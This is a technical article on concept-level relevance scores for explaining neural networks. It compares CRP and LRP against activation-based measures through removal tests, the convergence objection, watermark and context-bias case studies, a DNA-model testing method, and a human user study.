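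A high activation can prevent a unit from having any relevance. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(x1 − 2·x2). When x1 = 5 and x2 = 4, the total is −3, so the unit outputs zero and neither input gets relevance through it. With the weaker activations x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the unit outputs 1 and both inputs can get relevance through it.

The paper also examines one VGG-16 channel that responds to cars and coarse patterns. Eight of the ten classes that activate it most on average are kinds of car, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. The three classes for which it is most relevant are alligators, limousines and crocodiles. In the image for which it is most relevant, an alligator, the channel has 5.1% of the layer's absolute relevance and ranks second in the layer. In the image that activates it most, an ambulance, it has 0.8% and ranks 27th.

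Achtibat and colleagues chose the alligator image for its high relevance, so the 5.1% is not surprising. The ambulance is better evidence, because if activation were a good substitute for relevance, it should have worked best on the image with the highest activation. The ambulance's 0.8% is still about four times an equal share among 512 channels, so the channel had some relevance there, but much less than its activation suggests.

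### Removal tests with single filters

A removal test checks a score against the network's behaviour. If a concept contributed a lot to the output, setting its activation to zero should usually change the output a lot. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied this test to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, using 100 ImageNet images. For each measure and image, they took the ten highest-scoring filters, switched each one off separately, and recorded the fall in the logit. They also trained small classifiers on only a few selected filters to test whether filters that score highly for a class are useful for recognising it.

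| Measure | Correlation with removal effect | Accuracy with five selected filters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% |

Internal influence measures sensitivity. It accumulates the gradient along the same path as conductance but leaves out the change in the unit. Both tests suggest that activation is a poor guide to importance, but they disagree about the best measure. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard the 0.92 correlation as an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient. That is a reason not to call gradient times activation the better measure in general. It is still the best choice for predicting the effect of removing one filter, and the plain LRP rule gives nearly the same values. Each measure was tested on its own ten filters and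 not on a common set, which makes comparisons between the correlations less reliable.

The filters with the highest conductance were also important as a group. On average, removing 3.7 of these filters, out of 5,484 in the network, was enough to change the predicted class. Only three of the 100 images required removing more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images.

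### Removing concepts in order of relevance

Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP's ranking on 250 ImageNet images that VGG-16 had classified with a probability above 50%. They ranked the 512 channels in a late layer by concept score, then set them to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant, and measured the output after each step. They also counted how many channels it takes to account for a given share of the positive relevance.

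| Percentage | Channels removed until the output fell by this much | Channels needed to cover this much positive relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14 | 58 |
| 90% | 16 | 74 |
| 95% | 20 | 100 |

When the channels were removed in reverse order, the output stayed above 15% of its original value until about 508 of the 512 were gone. The ranking therefore separates channels that matter from channels that do not. But the test is weak because it compares the ranking only with its own reverse, and a ranking by activation might also have passed.

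Removing 14 channels lowered the output by 85%, although those channels hold much less than 85% of the positive relevance. Negative relevance can explain part of the difference. Suppose the positive relevance in a layer totals +10 and the negative relevance totals −4, so the logit is 6. Removing half of the positive relevance lowers the logit by 5, or 83%, because all the negative contributions remain. Negative relevance is also why removing channels in order from least to most relevant tends to raise the output at first.

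In a ResNet34, some layers receive far more relevance than others because of the skip connections. Removing channels from a layer with about 52% of the relevance greatly reduced the network's confidence. In a layer with about 0.6%, removing every channel left the confidence above 80% of its original level. That layer's small total therefore correctly indicated that the network depended little on its channels.

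Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparisons in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They extended CRP to models that outline objects or draw boxes around them. For 100 random predictions per model, they removed channels in order of their score on each measure and recorded how far the logits fell, averaging over several layers. Higher values are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

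| Ranking by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| LRP, γ rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| LRP, ε rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Highest activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Average activation | 2.91 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

All three LRP rules beat both activation measures on every model. They also did so in a second test, which started with every channel at zero and restored the most relevant ones first, although in one case the margin was only 1.37 to 1.35. The plain gradient ignores how active a channel is, but it beat every LRP rule in both tests on DeepLabV3+ and did best in the second test on the UNet. Dreyer and colleagues observe that the gradient and the ε rule often cause the steepest fall, while the γ and z⁺ rules often do better once many channels are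 gone.

The evidence fairly consistently favors relevance over activation, but no single LRP rule is best in every case. Both sets of tests come from CRP's developers, date from 2022 and 2023, and cover only convolutional networks.

### Why removal and contribution can disagree

A removal effect is not the true value that every other measure should match. It can miss concepts that matter when the network has two routes to the same output. Suppose two units both have an activation of 4, and the output is their sum, capped at 4:

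f = min(h1 + h2, 4) = 4 − ReLU(4 − h1 − h2) = 4

Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to sustain it, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Each unit has a Shapley value of 2, and also a conductance of 2 if both activations grow evenly from zero.

The plain LRP rule fails here too. The ReLU is inactive, so the constant 4 receives all the relevance and both units score zero. Gradient times activation is also zero, because a small change in either unit does not affect the capped output. Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss the same problem, called saturation, for a single unit and give it as a reason to follow the whole path from a baseline. A CRP user can at least notice the problem, because the concept scores add up to much less than the logit.

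This redundancy appears to vary between networks. A few filters determined most of GoogLeNet's predictions, but in a text classifier that Dhamdhere and colleagues trained on reviews, many filters influenced every prediction. In such a network, removing concepts one at a time can make them all look unimportant.

In the network with the bias of −3, by contrast, A and B depended on each other to pass the threshold, and their separate removal effects added up to 5 although the output was only 3. Removing concepts in pairs or groups shows which case applies. Two concepts are at least partly redundant if removing them together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and they depend on each other if the joint effect is smaller.

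To remove a concept, we also have to choose what replaces it. If A's average activation over many images were 3, we could set it to 3 instead of 0. The output would then fall from 3 to 2, and A's removal effect would be 1 instead of 3. Zero is a normal value for a single channel after a ReLU, but a layer with 508 of its 512 channels at zero is unlike anything that occurred in training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists implausible explanations as a common result of such unnatural perturbations.

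Using activations from real images reduces this problem. Achtibat and colleagues studied a skin-lesion classifier that reacted to coloured plasters. They replaced the activations at the plaster's position with the average activations of an image that showed only skin. The result measures the effect of replacing plaster with skin, which is easier to interpret than the effect of setting the activations to zero, but it applies only to that replacement.

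Another check is to remove a concept on inputs where it should not matter. Dreyer and colleagues found that a YOLOv6 model used dog-related channels to detect frisbees. Removing those channels lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% when a dog was in the image and had no significant effect when there was no dog. This difference makes it unlikely that the logit fell just because the removal damaged the network.

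### Do the rules lose information about later layers?

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) raises the more basic objection that heatmaps from many methods that modify the gradient, including LRP with the z⁺ rule, hardly depend on the network's later layers. The network distinguishes between the classes in those layers, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on them cannot explain the prediction.

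The cause is easy to see in a network with two units per layer. Under the z⁺ rule, no unit passes on a negative share. Suppose each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other one. We can start with one point of relevance on either unit and follow it down:

| Layers passed | Starting from the first unit | Starting from the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
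| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.5008, 0.4992 | 0.4992, 0.5008 |

After relevance has passed through four layers, its starting point has little effect on how it is distributed. Each layer's shares form a matrix without negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the later layers can change only the heatmap's strength, not its pattern. In convolutional layers, the effect is slower and partly local, because each unit passes relevance only to nearby positions.

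The plain rule avoids this because its shares can be negative, and mixing positive and negative shares keeps the patterns apart.

The experiments used 200 images and three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For a picture with a cat and a dog, the z⁺ rule produced almost identical heatmaps on VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". In another test, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from two random vectors and measured how similar the resulting patterns were. For most methods, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same pattern. The plain LRP rule and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, did not converge, but DeepLIFT did once they changed it so that positive and negative relevance could no longer mix.

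Researchers had already noticed that some heatmaps were insensitive to the class, and LRP's developers had proposed using different rules in different layers. Sixt and colleagues tested a combination that used the plain rule in the fully connected layers and rules that separate positive from negative contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the heatmaps now changed when they randomised the later layers, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions rather than in the finer pattern. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem. Subtracting the heatmap for all other classes had also been proposed, but it did not remove the underlying convergence either.

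*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues in response that these heatmaps represent the input information a network uses, rather than scores of the inputs. If that is right, the heatmaps are still useful for finding out what the network used. But it would undermine regional concept scores, which add up pixel values as if each one were a contribution.

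### What the objection means for a concept score

How far the objection affects a concept score depends on whether the convergence happens above or below the concept's layer.

Below layer l, the convergence may erase nearly all trace of where the map's relevance came from, but it does not change the map's total. In the matrix notation of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025), every column of shares adds up to 1 if a method conserves relevance. The columns of a product of such matrices also add up to 1, even if the product has rank 1. In the table above, every pair of values still adds up to 1 after four layers.

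Regional scores are not protected in this way. If convergence were complete, every concept's map would have the same pattern, and the concept with the highest total score would also have the highest score in every region. In the concept atlas of the Northern Flicker, different channels score highest in different parts of the bird, so convergence was not complete there. A channel's relevance starts at certain positions, and the convolutions below keep it roughly in place. Fine detail within a region is less trustworthy, because two channels with relevance at the same position may get similar patterns regardless of what they respond to.

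Above layer l, the objection affects the score itself. Suppose the two units at the top of the table stand for "cat" and "dog", each with a logit of 10. Four layers further down, the two concepts would score 5.008 and 4.992 for "cat", and 4.992 and 5.008 for "dog". The scores for each class would add up to exactly 10 but would barely distinguish the two classes.

Late layers should be fairly safe, since few or no layers above them use the z⁺ rule. For example, the scores of the button channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 nearly reversed between "remote control" and "laptop". Early layers are more doubtful. In the removal test on VGG-16, confidence fell more slowly when Achtibat and colleagues removed channels from earlier layers. They attribute this to the basic features in those layers, which many classes share and which can partly replace one another. But confidence would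 also fall more slowly if the ranking had lost information about the class, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Using the plain or ε rule above the concept's layer would avoid the convergence, and smoother rules could still produce the map below that layer. The scores may be less stable, though. Dreyer and colleagues found that concept scores varied 2.4 to 3.4 times as much between predictions of the same class with the ε rule as with the z⁺ rule. They interpret high variation as noise. But if the z⁺ rule loses information about later layers, that would also make its scores look stable, even where the network processes two images of the same class differently.

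Sixt and colleagues' test, which explains a different output, also works for concept scores. One computes the scores for the predicted class and for an unrelated class, then divides each score by the total for its class. If the resulting shares are nearly the same for both classes, the ranking reflects what is active in the image, not why the network predicted that class.

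## What the score is used for

The most direct use of concept scores is to rank a layer's channels for one prediction. For the photograph of the Northern Flicker, Achtibat and colleagues took the most relevant channels in a middle layer of their bird classifier, a ResNet34, and looked up what each one responds to:

| Channel | Their name for it | Main location on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 210 and 130 | Dots | Torso |
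| 10 | Red spot | Head |
| 187 | Black eyes | Head |
| 19 | Elongated dots and stripes | Wings |

The dotted texture contributed most. The example images for channel 10 are all red, so the colour of the stripe on the head mattered too, which the heatmap could not show.

A concept can have a high score without setting the predicted species apart from others. Black eyes contributed to the logit for "Northern Flicker", but many other birds have them. To find out what separates the flicker from a similar woodpecker, one would have to compute each concept's score for both outputs and compare them.

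A ranking can also raise doubts about a correct prediction. VGG-16 assigned the class "swimming trunk" to a photograph of a man standing in water. Of the five most relevant channels in its last convolutional layer, three responded to the upper body, skin and hair, two to water, and none to the trunks. Achtibat and colleagues regard this as a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the top five of 512 channels are not enough to confirm it. A channel for trunks might rank sixth, or several weaker channels might represent them together. Testing the model on a photograph of swimming trunks in a shop, or of a man in the sea wearing something else, would be more direct.

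Dreyer and colleagues found that, in their segmentation and detection models, such a list would have to include between 18% and 53% of a layer's channels to cover 80% of the relevance, depending on the model and the LRP rule. With activations in place of relevance, it would have to include between 44% and 68%. Relevance therefore gives shorter lists, but the top five channels are still a small part of the explanation.

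Some rankings are also hard to interpret. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five top-ranked channels in one VGG-16 layer had their relevance on the animal's face, but Achtibat and colleagues could not tell what most of them contributed there. The fifth seemed to respond to some tapered shape. Even if the scores are sound, they don't help a reader who cannot name the concepts.

### Choosing example images

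The names in these rankings come from example images. The usual way to find them, activation maximization, is to search a dataset for the images that activate a channel most. Relevance Maximization, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced together with CRP, ranks the images by relevance instead:

T(x) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ)

Here i runs over the positions in the channel, so T(x) is the channel's concept score for image x. The software computes T(x) for every image in the dataset, sorts the images by score and keeps the top few, often eight. This took 27 minutes on the GTX 1080 Ti for 50,000 ImageNet images and all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16.

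A whole photograph usually contains much more than the concept, so the software crops each example to the part that can affect the channel's most relevant unit. It then computes a CRP map and blacks out the parts of the image where the map is below 40% of its maximum. In one set of uncropped examples, a red dot on a bird's head stood out most, and Achtibat and colleagues admit that it misled them too. The cropped and masked versions showed that the channel responded to the stripes on the bird's breast.

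Relevance and activation can point to different concepts even in the first layer of a network. In the bird classifier, channels 38 and 55 of that layer both activate strongly on green images, but the examples with the highest relevance for channel 55 show yellow. First-layer weights apply directly to pixel colours, so they can be used to check this. Both filters have large weights for green, but channel 38 suppresses red and channel 55 suppresses blue. Yellow light mixes red and green, so it activates channel 55 much more than channel 38. The weights, which don't depend on LRP, therefore support the relevance-based examples.

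The condition set also makes it possible to find examples for each class separately. If the backward pass starts at the "strawberry" output, the search finds images in which the channel contributed to "strawberry", regardless of their labels. One VGG-16 channel contributed most, on average, to "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". Its examples for these classes show red berries, red stripes and the red skin on a hen's head. They suggest that the channel detects red, which is harder to see from eight images that mix the classes.

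Achtibat and colleagues also tested how much the examples depend on whether values within a channel are summed or the maximum is taken. The two criteria agreed more often for relevance than for activation. For one VGG-16 channel, both relevance criteria and the summed activation selected maritime scenes, while the maximum activation mostly selected the legs of long-haired dogs. Relevance-based examples are therefore more stable, though they could still give a wrong idea of the channel. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both kinds of example, since activation shows what a channel can respond to and relevance shows what the network mostly uses it for.

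### Tracing a watermark

A photograph of a safe led to the discovery of the thin white strokes of channel 361, the earlier example of a channel with several meanings. A VGG-16 had classified the photograph correctly, but the heatmap marked a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. Researchers call such a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it.

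Achtibat and colleagues computed regional scores for the band to find the channels responsible. Channels 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486 scored highest. The images that activated these channels most showed white strokes in general, whereas the images with the highest relevance showed mainly written characters.

They then set the 20 channels with the highest regional scores to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four most probable classes. The channels helped the network recognise the safe but did not determine the class. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network also relies on legitimate features and works correctly on safes without a watermark.

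One photograph is weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion. Other channels may also respond to the watermark, and they remained active. Setting a channel to zero also removes what it detected elsewhere in the image, so the test does not isolate the watermark's effect. Painting over the watermark and rerunning the network would isolate that effect.

The search can also run in the other direction, from a channel to the classes that depend on it. Achtibat and colleagues found the other uses of channel 361 this way, such as detecting watermarks on pictures of whistles and mops. Many of these watermarks are so faint that people checking the dataset could easily miss them, but CRP maps confirmed that the channel's relevance for these classes came from the letters.

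The channel's response to puma whiskers and spider webs is legitimate, so deleting the channel could make the network worse at recognizing pumas and spider webs. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting the network only for the affected classes. The concept score suits this because it is computed for one output, so the same channel can be suspect for "safe" and harmless for "puma".

### Measuring reliance on the background

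A network that detects a frisbee partly by the dog next to it is harder to judge than one that relies on a watermark, which is easy to recognise as irrelevant once someone has noticed it. Dreyer and colleagues studied this use of context in their segmentation and detection models. An ordinary heatmap for such a model often just resembles the object's outline, so it shows little about how the model found the object.

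Since the datasets include the true outline or box of each object, it is possible to add up a concept's relevance separately inside and outside it. Dreyer and colleagues define the context score of a concept as

C = average over images of (positive relevance outside the object / all positive relevance)

If a concept has 6 points of positive relevance on the object and 2 points around it, the fraction outside the object is 2/8 = 0.25 for this image. A value near 0 means the concept describes the object, and a value near 1 means it describes the surroundings.

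Because the context score leaves out negative relevance, it stays between 0 and 1 and can count background relevance that cancels out in the signed concept score.

In a late layer of the YOLOv6 detector, several concepts for "person" mainly described things other than people, such as kites, horses, beaches and splashing water. A concept's role also changed with the class. One channel for wave-like textures responded to blankets when the model detected beds, to feathers when it detected birds, and to the surrounding water when it detected boats. The channel therefore described the object for beds and birds but the background for boats, so an average over all classes would be misleading.

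To check the context scores, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of 60 detections with noise or plain colours and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. Concepts with high context scores should change most. They compared three ways of locating a concept: the CRP map at the input, the channel's relevance in its own layer, and the channel's activation. The first four columns show correlations with the measured change, and the last shows the typical difference between the two values:

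| Concept located by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP map | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Relevance in the layer | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Activation | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Activation gives context scores that are far too high. In an image with several giraffes, a channel for giraffe skin pattern activates on all of them, but when the model detects one giraffe, the others count as background. The channel's relevance is specific to the detected animal. The finer CRP map improves only slightly on the layer's own relevance, except for YOLOv5. Layer relevance takes less compute and would probably be enough for a quick survey of many concepts.

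In the detectors, the backward pass starts from the logit, so a new background that lowers the logit can also lower the scores of concepts that lie entirely on the object. Some of the change this test measures may therefore be unrelated to where a concept is.

Changing the image or the concepts gives stronger evidence. When Dreyer and colleagues painted the dog out of a picture, YOLOv6 no longer detected the frisbee. They also removed person concepts when the model was detecting surfboards, and surfboard concepts when it was detecting people. Removing the person concepts had the larger effect, and in some images removing only three background concepts made the model miss the surfboard. This may be because 97% of the training images with a surfboard also show a person, but only 5% of those with a person show a surfboard. People are therefore a useful clue to surfboards, but surfboards would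 help the model find few of the people.

### Describing a prediction by all its scores

The scores of all concepts in a layer form a vector that describes how the network arrived at a prediction. Two images can have the same class and logit but very different vectors. For example, with two concepts, A and B, one image might have the scores (4, 2) and another (1, 5). Both logits are 6, but A contributes most to the first prediction and B to the second.

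One can use such vectors to find typical and unusual decisions. The simplest approach is to average the vectors of a class and measure how far each new prediction is from that average. If most images of a class have scores close to (4, 2), then (1, 5) stands out, even though the network is just as confident. Dividing each vector by its logit first keeps a prediction from looking unusual just because it is confident, since (8, 4) describes the same mixture of concepts as (4, 2) with twice the evidence.

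A single average doesn't represent a class well if the network recognises that class in more than one way. If half of the images have the scores (5, 1) and half have (1, 5), the average is (3, 3), which is typical of neither half. In that case, it is better to group similar score vectors first and use the centre of each group as a prototype. A prediction far from every prototype may be correct, but it is worth checking.

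Scores within a class can vary because there are several strategies, but Dreyer and colleagues treated all of this variation as noise. In the example with two groups, the scores would vary a lot even though each group is perfectly consistent. Looking for groups before measuring variation would distinguish differences between strategies from noise.

### Testing units in a DNA model

When scores are collected over many inputs, some of the hundreds of units will appear important by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, a method that selects units while limiting the risk of false findings, and applies it to a network that takes DNA sequences as input.

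The network predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is in different cell types. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short DNA patterns called motifs and regulate nearby genes, so a motif is a natural concept for such a network. But nobody can recognise a motif from a heatmap over a row of letters. Identifying one takes further analysis, so it is useful to know which units are worth analysing.

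To compute the concept score for a DNA sequence, unit and cell type, CUTTIE starts the backward pass at the output for that cell type and sums the unit's relevance, read at the unit's own layer, over all positions in the sequence. It then subtracts the unit's average score over all cell types, so scores of 5, 3 and 1 for three cell types become 2, 0 and −2. A unit that contributes equally to every cell type gets zeros, because it does not help tell them apart.

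The test does not ask whether a unit contributed to the prediction, which the score already measures. It asks whether the scores carry information about the measured accessibility that the scores of the other units in the layer do not. The procedure is as follows:

1. On one part of the data, group the units into a tree. Units with strongly correlated scores end up in the same small cluster, and the root of the tree contains the whole layer.
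2. On another part, predict both the measured responses and the scores of a cluster from the scores of all units outside it.
3. Check whether the remaining errors of the two predictions are correlated. If they are, the cluster has information that the rest of the layer lacks.
4. Begin at the root and test the smaller clusters inside a cluster only if the larger one passed.

To pass, a cluster C in a layer of M units must satisfy

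p_C · M / |C| ≤ α

where p_C is the p-value of its test, |C| is the number of units in it, and α is the accepted risk of at least one false finding in the whole tree. With 32 units and α = 0.05, the p-value must be at most 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a cluster of eight units, and about 0.0016 for a single unit.

If two units detect the same motif, neither adds much to the other, so testing them individually may miss both. They can still pass when tested together as a cluster. The guarantee holds only if the regressions in the second step are accurate enough, and the test can miss relationships that don't appear as a correlation between the errors.

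### Simulation and genomic results

The paper first tests CUTTIE on artificial DNA, where the correct answer is known. Each of 32 units detects one random motif of eight letters. Half of the motifs affect the response, and the artificial network uses half of the units, which gives four groups of eight:

| Motif affects the response | Network uses the unit | Found by testing activations | Found by testing concept scores |
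|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | No |

The units in the third row are shortcuts because the network relies on them although their motifs have no effect. In 200 repetitions per setting, the rate of false findings stayed close to the chosen 5%. However, the test needed at least about 2,000 sequences for its power to find the correct clusters to approach 1, and half of those sequences were used to build the tree.

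For comparison, the paper also reports results for selecting the eight units with the largest average absolute concept scores. This selection included shortcuts in almost every repetition and found only about half of the correct units. This is expected because the network uses the eight shortcuts just as much as the eight correct units. Ranking by relevance correctly identifies what the network uses, but it can't show whether the network is right to use it. CUTTIE can, because it compares the scores with measured responses.

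CUTTIE had more difficulty with correlated motifs. In one variation, four shortcuts had motifs that often occurred together with effective motifs, and the network ignored the effective motifs' own units. With enough data, CUTTIE selected these four shortcuts. This was correct by the test's definition because their scores carried information about the response, but their motifs had no causal effect. In another variation, units came in pairs whose motifs had a correlation of 0.9. CUTTIE needed 4,000 sequences to reliably find single units from their concept scores, but it identified almost every pair at all sample sizes.

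The real network takes 512-letter DNA sequences from zebrafish embryos and predicts their accessibility in 12 cell types. CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units in its five convolutional layers, with at most a 2.5% chance of any false finding. Units in the first layer were mostly specific to one cell type, while those in the second to fourth layers were often shared by several related types, such as the neural ones.

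The selected units were compared with a database of known motifs. Some matched transcription factors with a known role in the same cell type, such as GATA2 in endoderm and TP73 in epidermal cells. Motifs of the SOX family were common in neural cell types. The network was trained without any information about motifs, so these matches are independent evidence that the selected units represent something biological. They don't show that CUTTIE selects better units than a ranking would, because testing that would require making the same comparison for the units CUTTIE rejected. The error guarantee covers only the selection of units, not the names assigned to them through the motif search.

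### Pruning networks and scoring attention heads

Pruning permanently removes units from a network, usually to make it smaller and faster. Achtibat and colleagues mention earlier work that pruned networks by adding up each hidden unit's relevance over many inputs and removing the units with the least.

Positive and negative scores on different images can cancel when added together, and taking absolute values first avoids this. An average can also hide a channel that matters a lot for one rare class, so one should check the scores for each class before removing any channels.

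In a language model, the component can be an attention head instead of a channel, as in the 2019 study of multi-head self-attention. The score is then the sum of all the relevance that reaches the head's output. With CP-LRP, a head that works mainly by directing attention in a later layer would look dispensable. Before pruning such a head, one should switch it off temporarily and measure the effect.

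### Do the explanations help people?

All these uses depend on people being able to draw correct conclusions from concept-based explanations. In September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues tested whether they can, with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for paid online tasks. Most participants were presumably not experts in machine learning.

They trained two VGG-16 networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image as a clue. Participants saw explanations for images with such a border and had to decide whether it had influenced the prediction. Each of five explanation methods had its own group of 25 people. The CRP group saw maps for individual concepts together with example images from Relevance Maximization, and the other groups saw ordinary heatmaps. These are the results for three of the methods:

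| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. People were significantly more accurate with CRP than with each of the four other methods, which also included LRP and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Even with CRP, they wrongly blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no influence.

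Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. The group shown integrated gradients did little better than chance but reported the highest confidence, at about 77%, just ahead of the CRP group at 76%. Participants also rated the CRP explanations as the least clear, possibly because they contained more to look at.

The reported margins of error, between 2.4 and 3.8 percentage points, are about right for 170 independent answers. But the answers in each group came from only 25 people, and answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The advantage over Grad-CAM is large enough that the ranking of the methods may still hold.

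Participants also knew which artefact to look for, so the study did not test the harder task of finding an unknown shortcut, like the watermark on the safe.

The study also did not test the concept score by itself. Unlike the other groups, the CRP group saw separate maps for each concept and example images, and either could explain its better results. Participants could also easily spot a border in a map or an example without comparing how much each concept contributed. Testing whether the sums help would require giving two groups the same maps and examples and showing the scores to only one.
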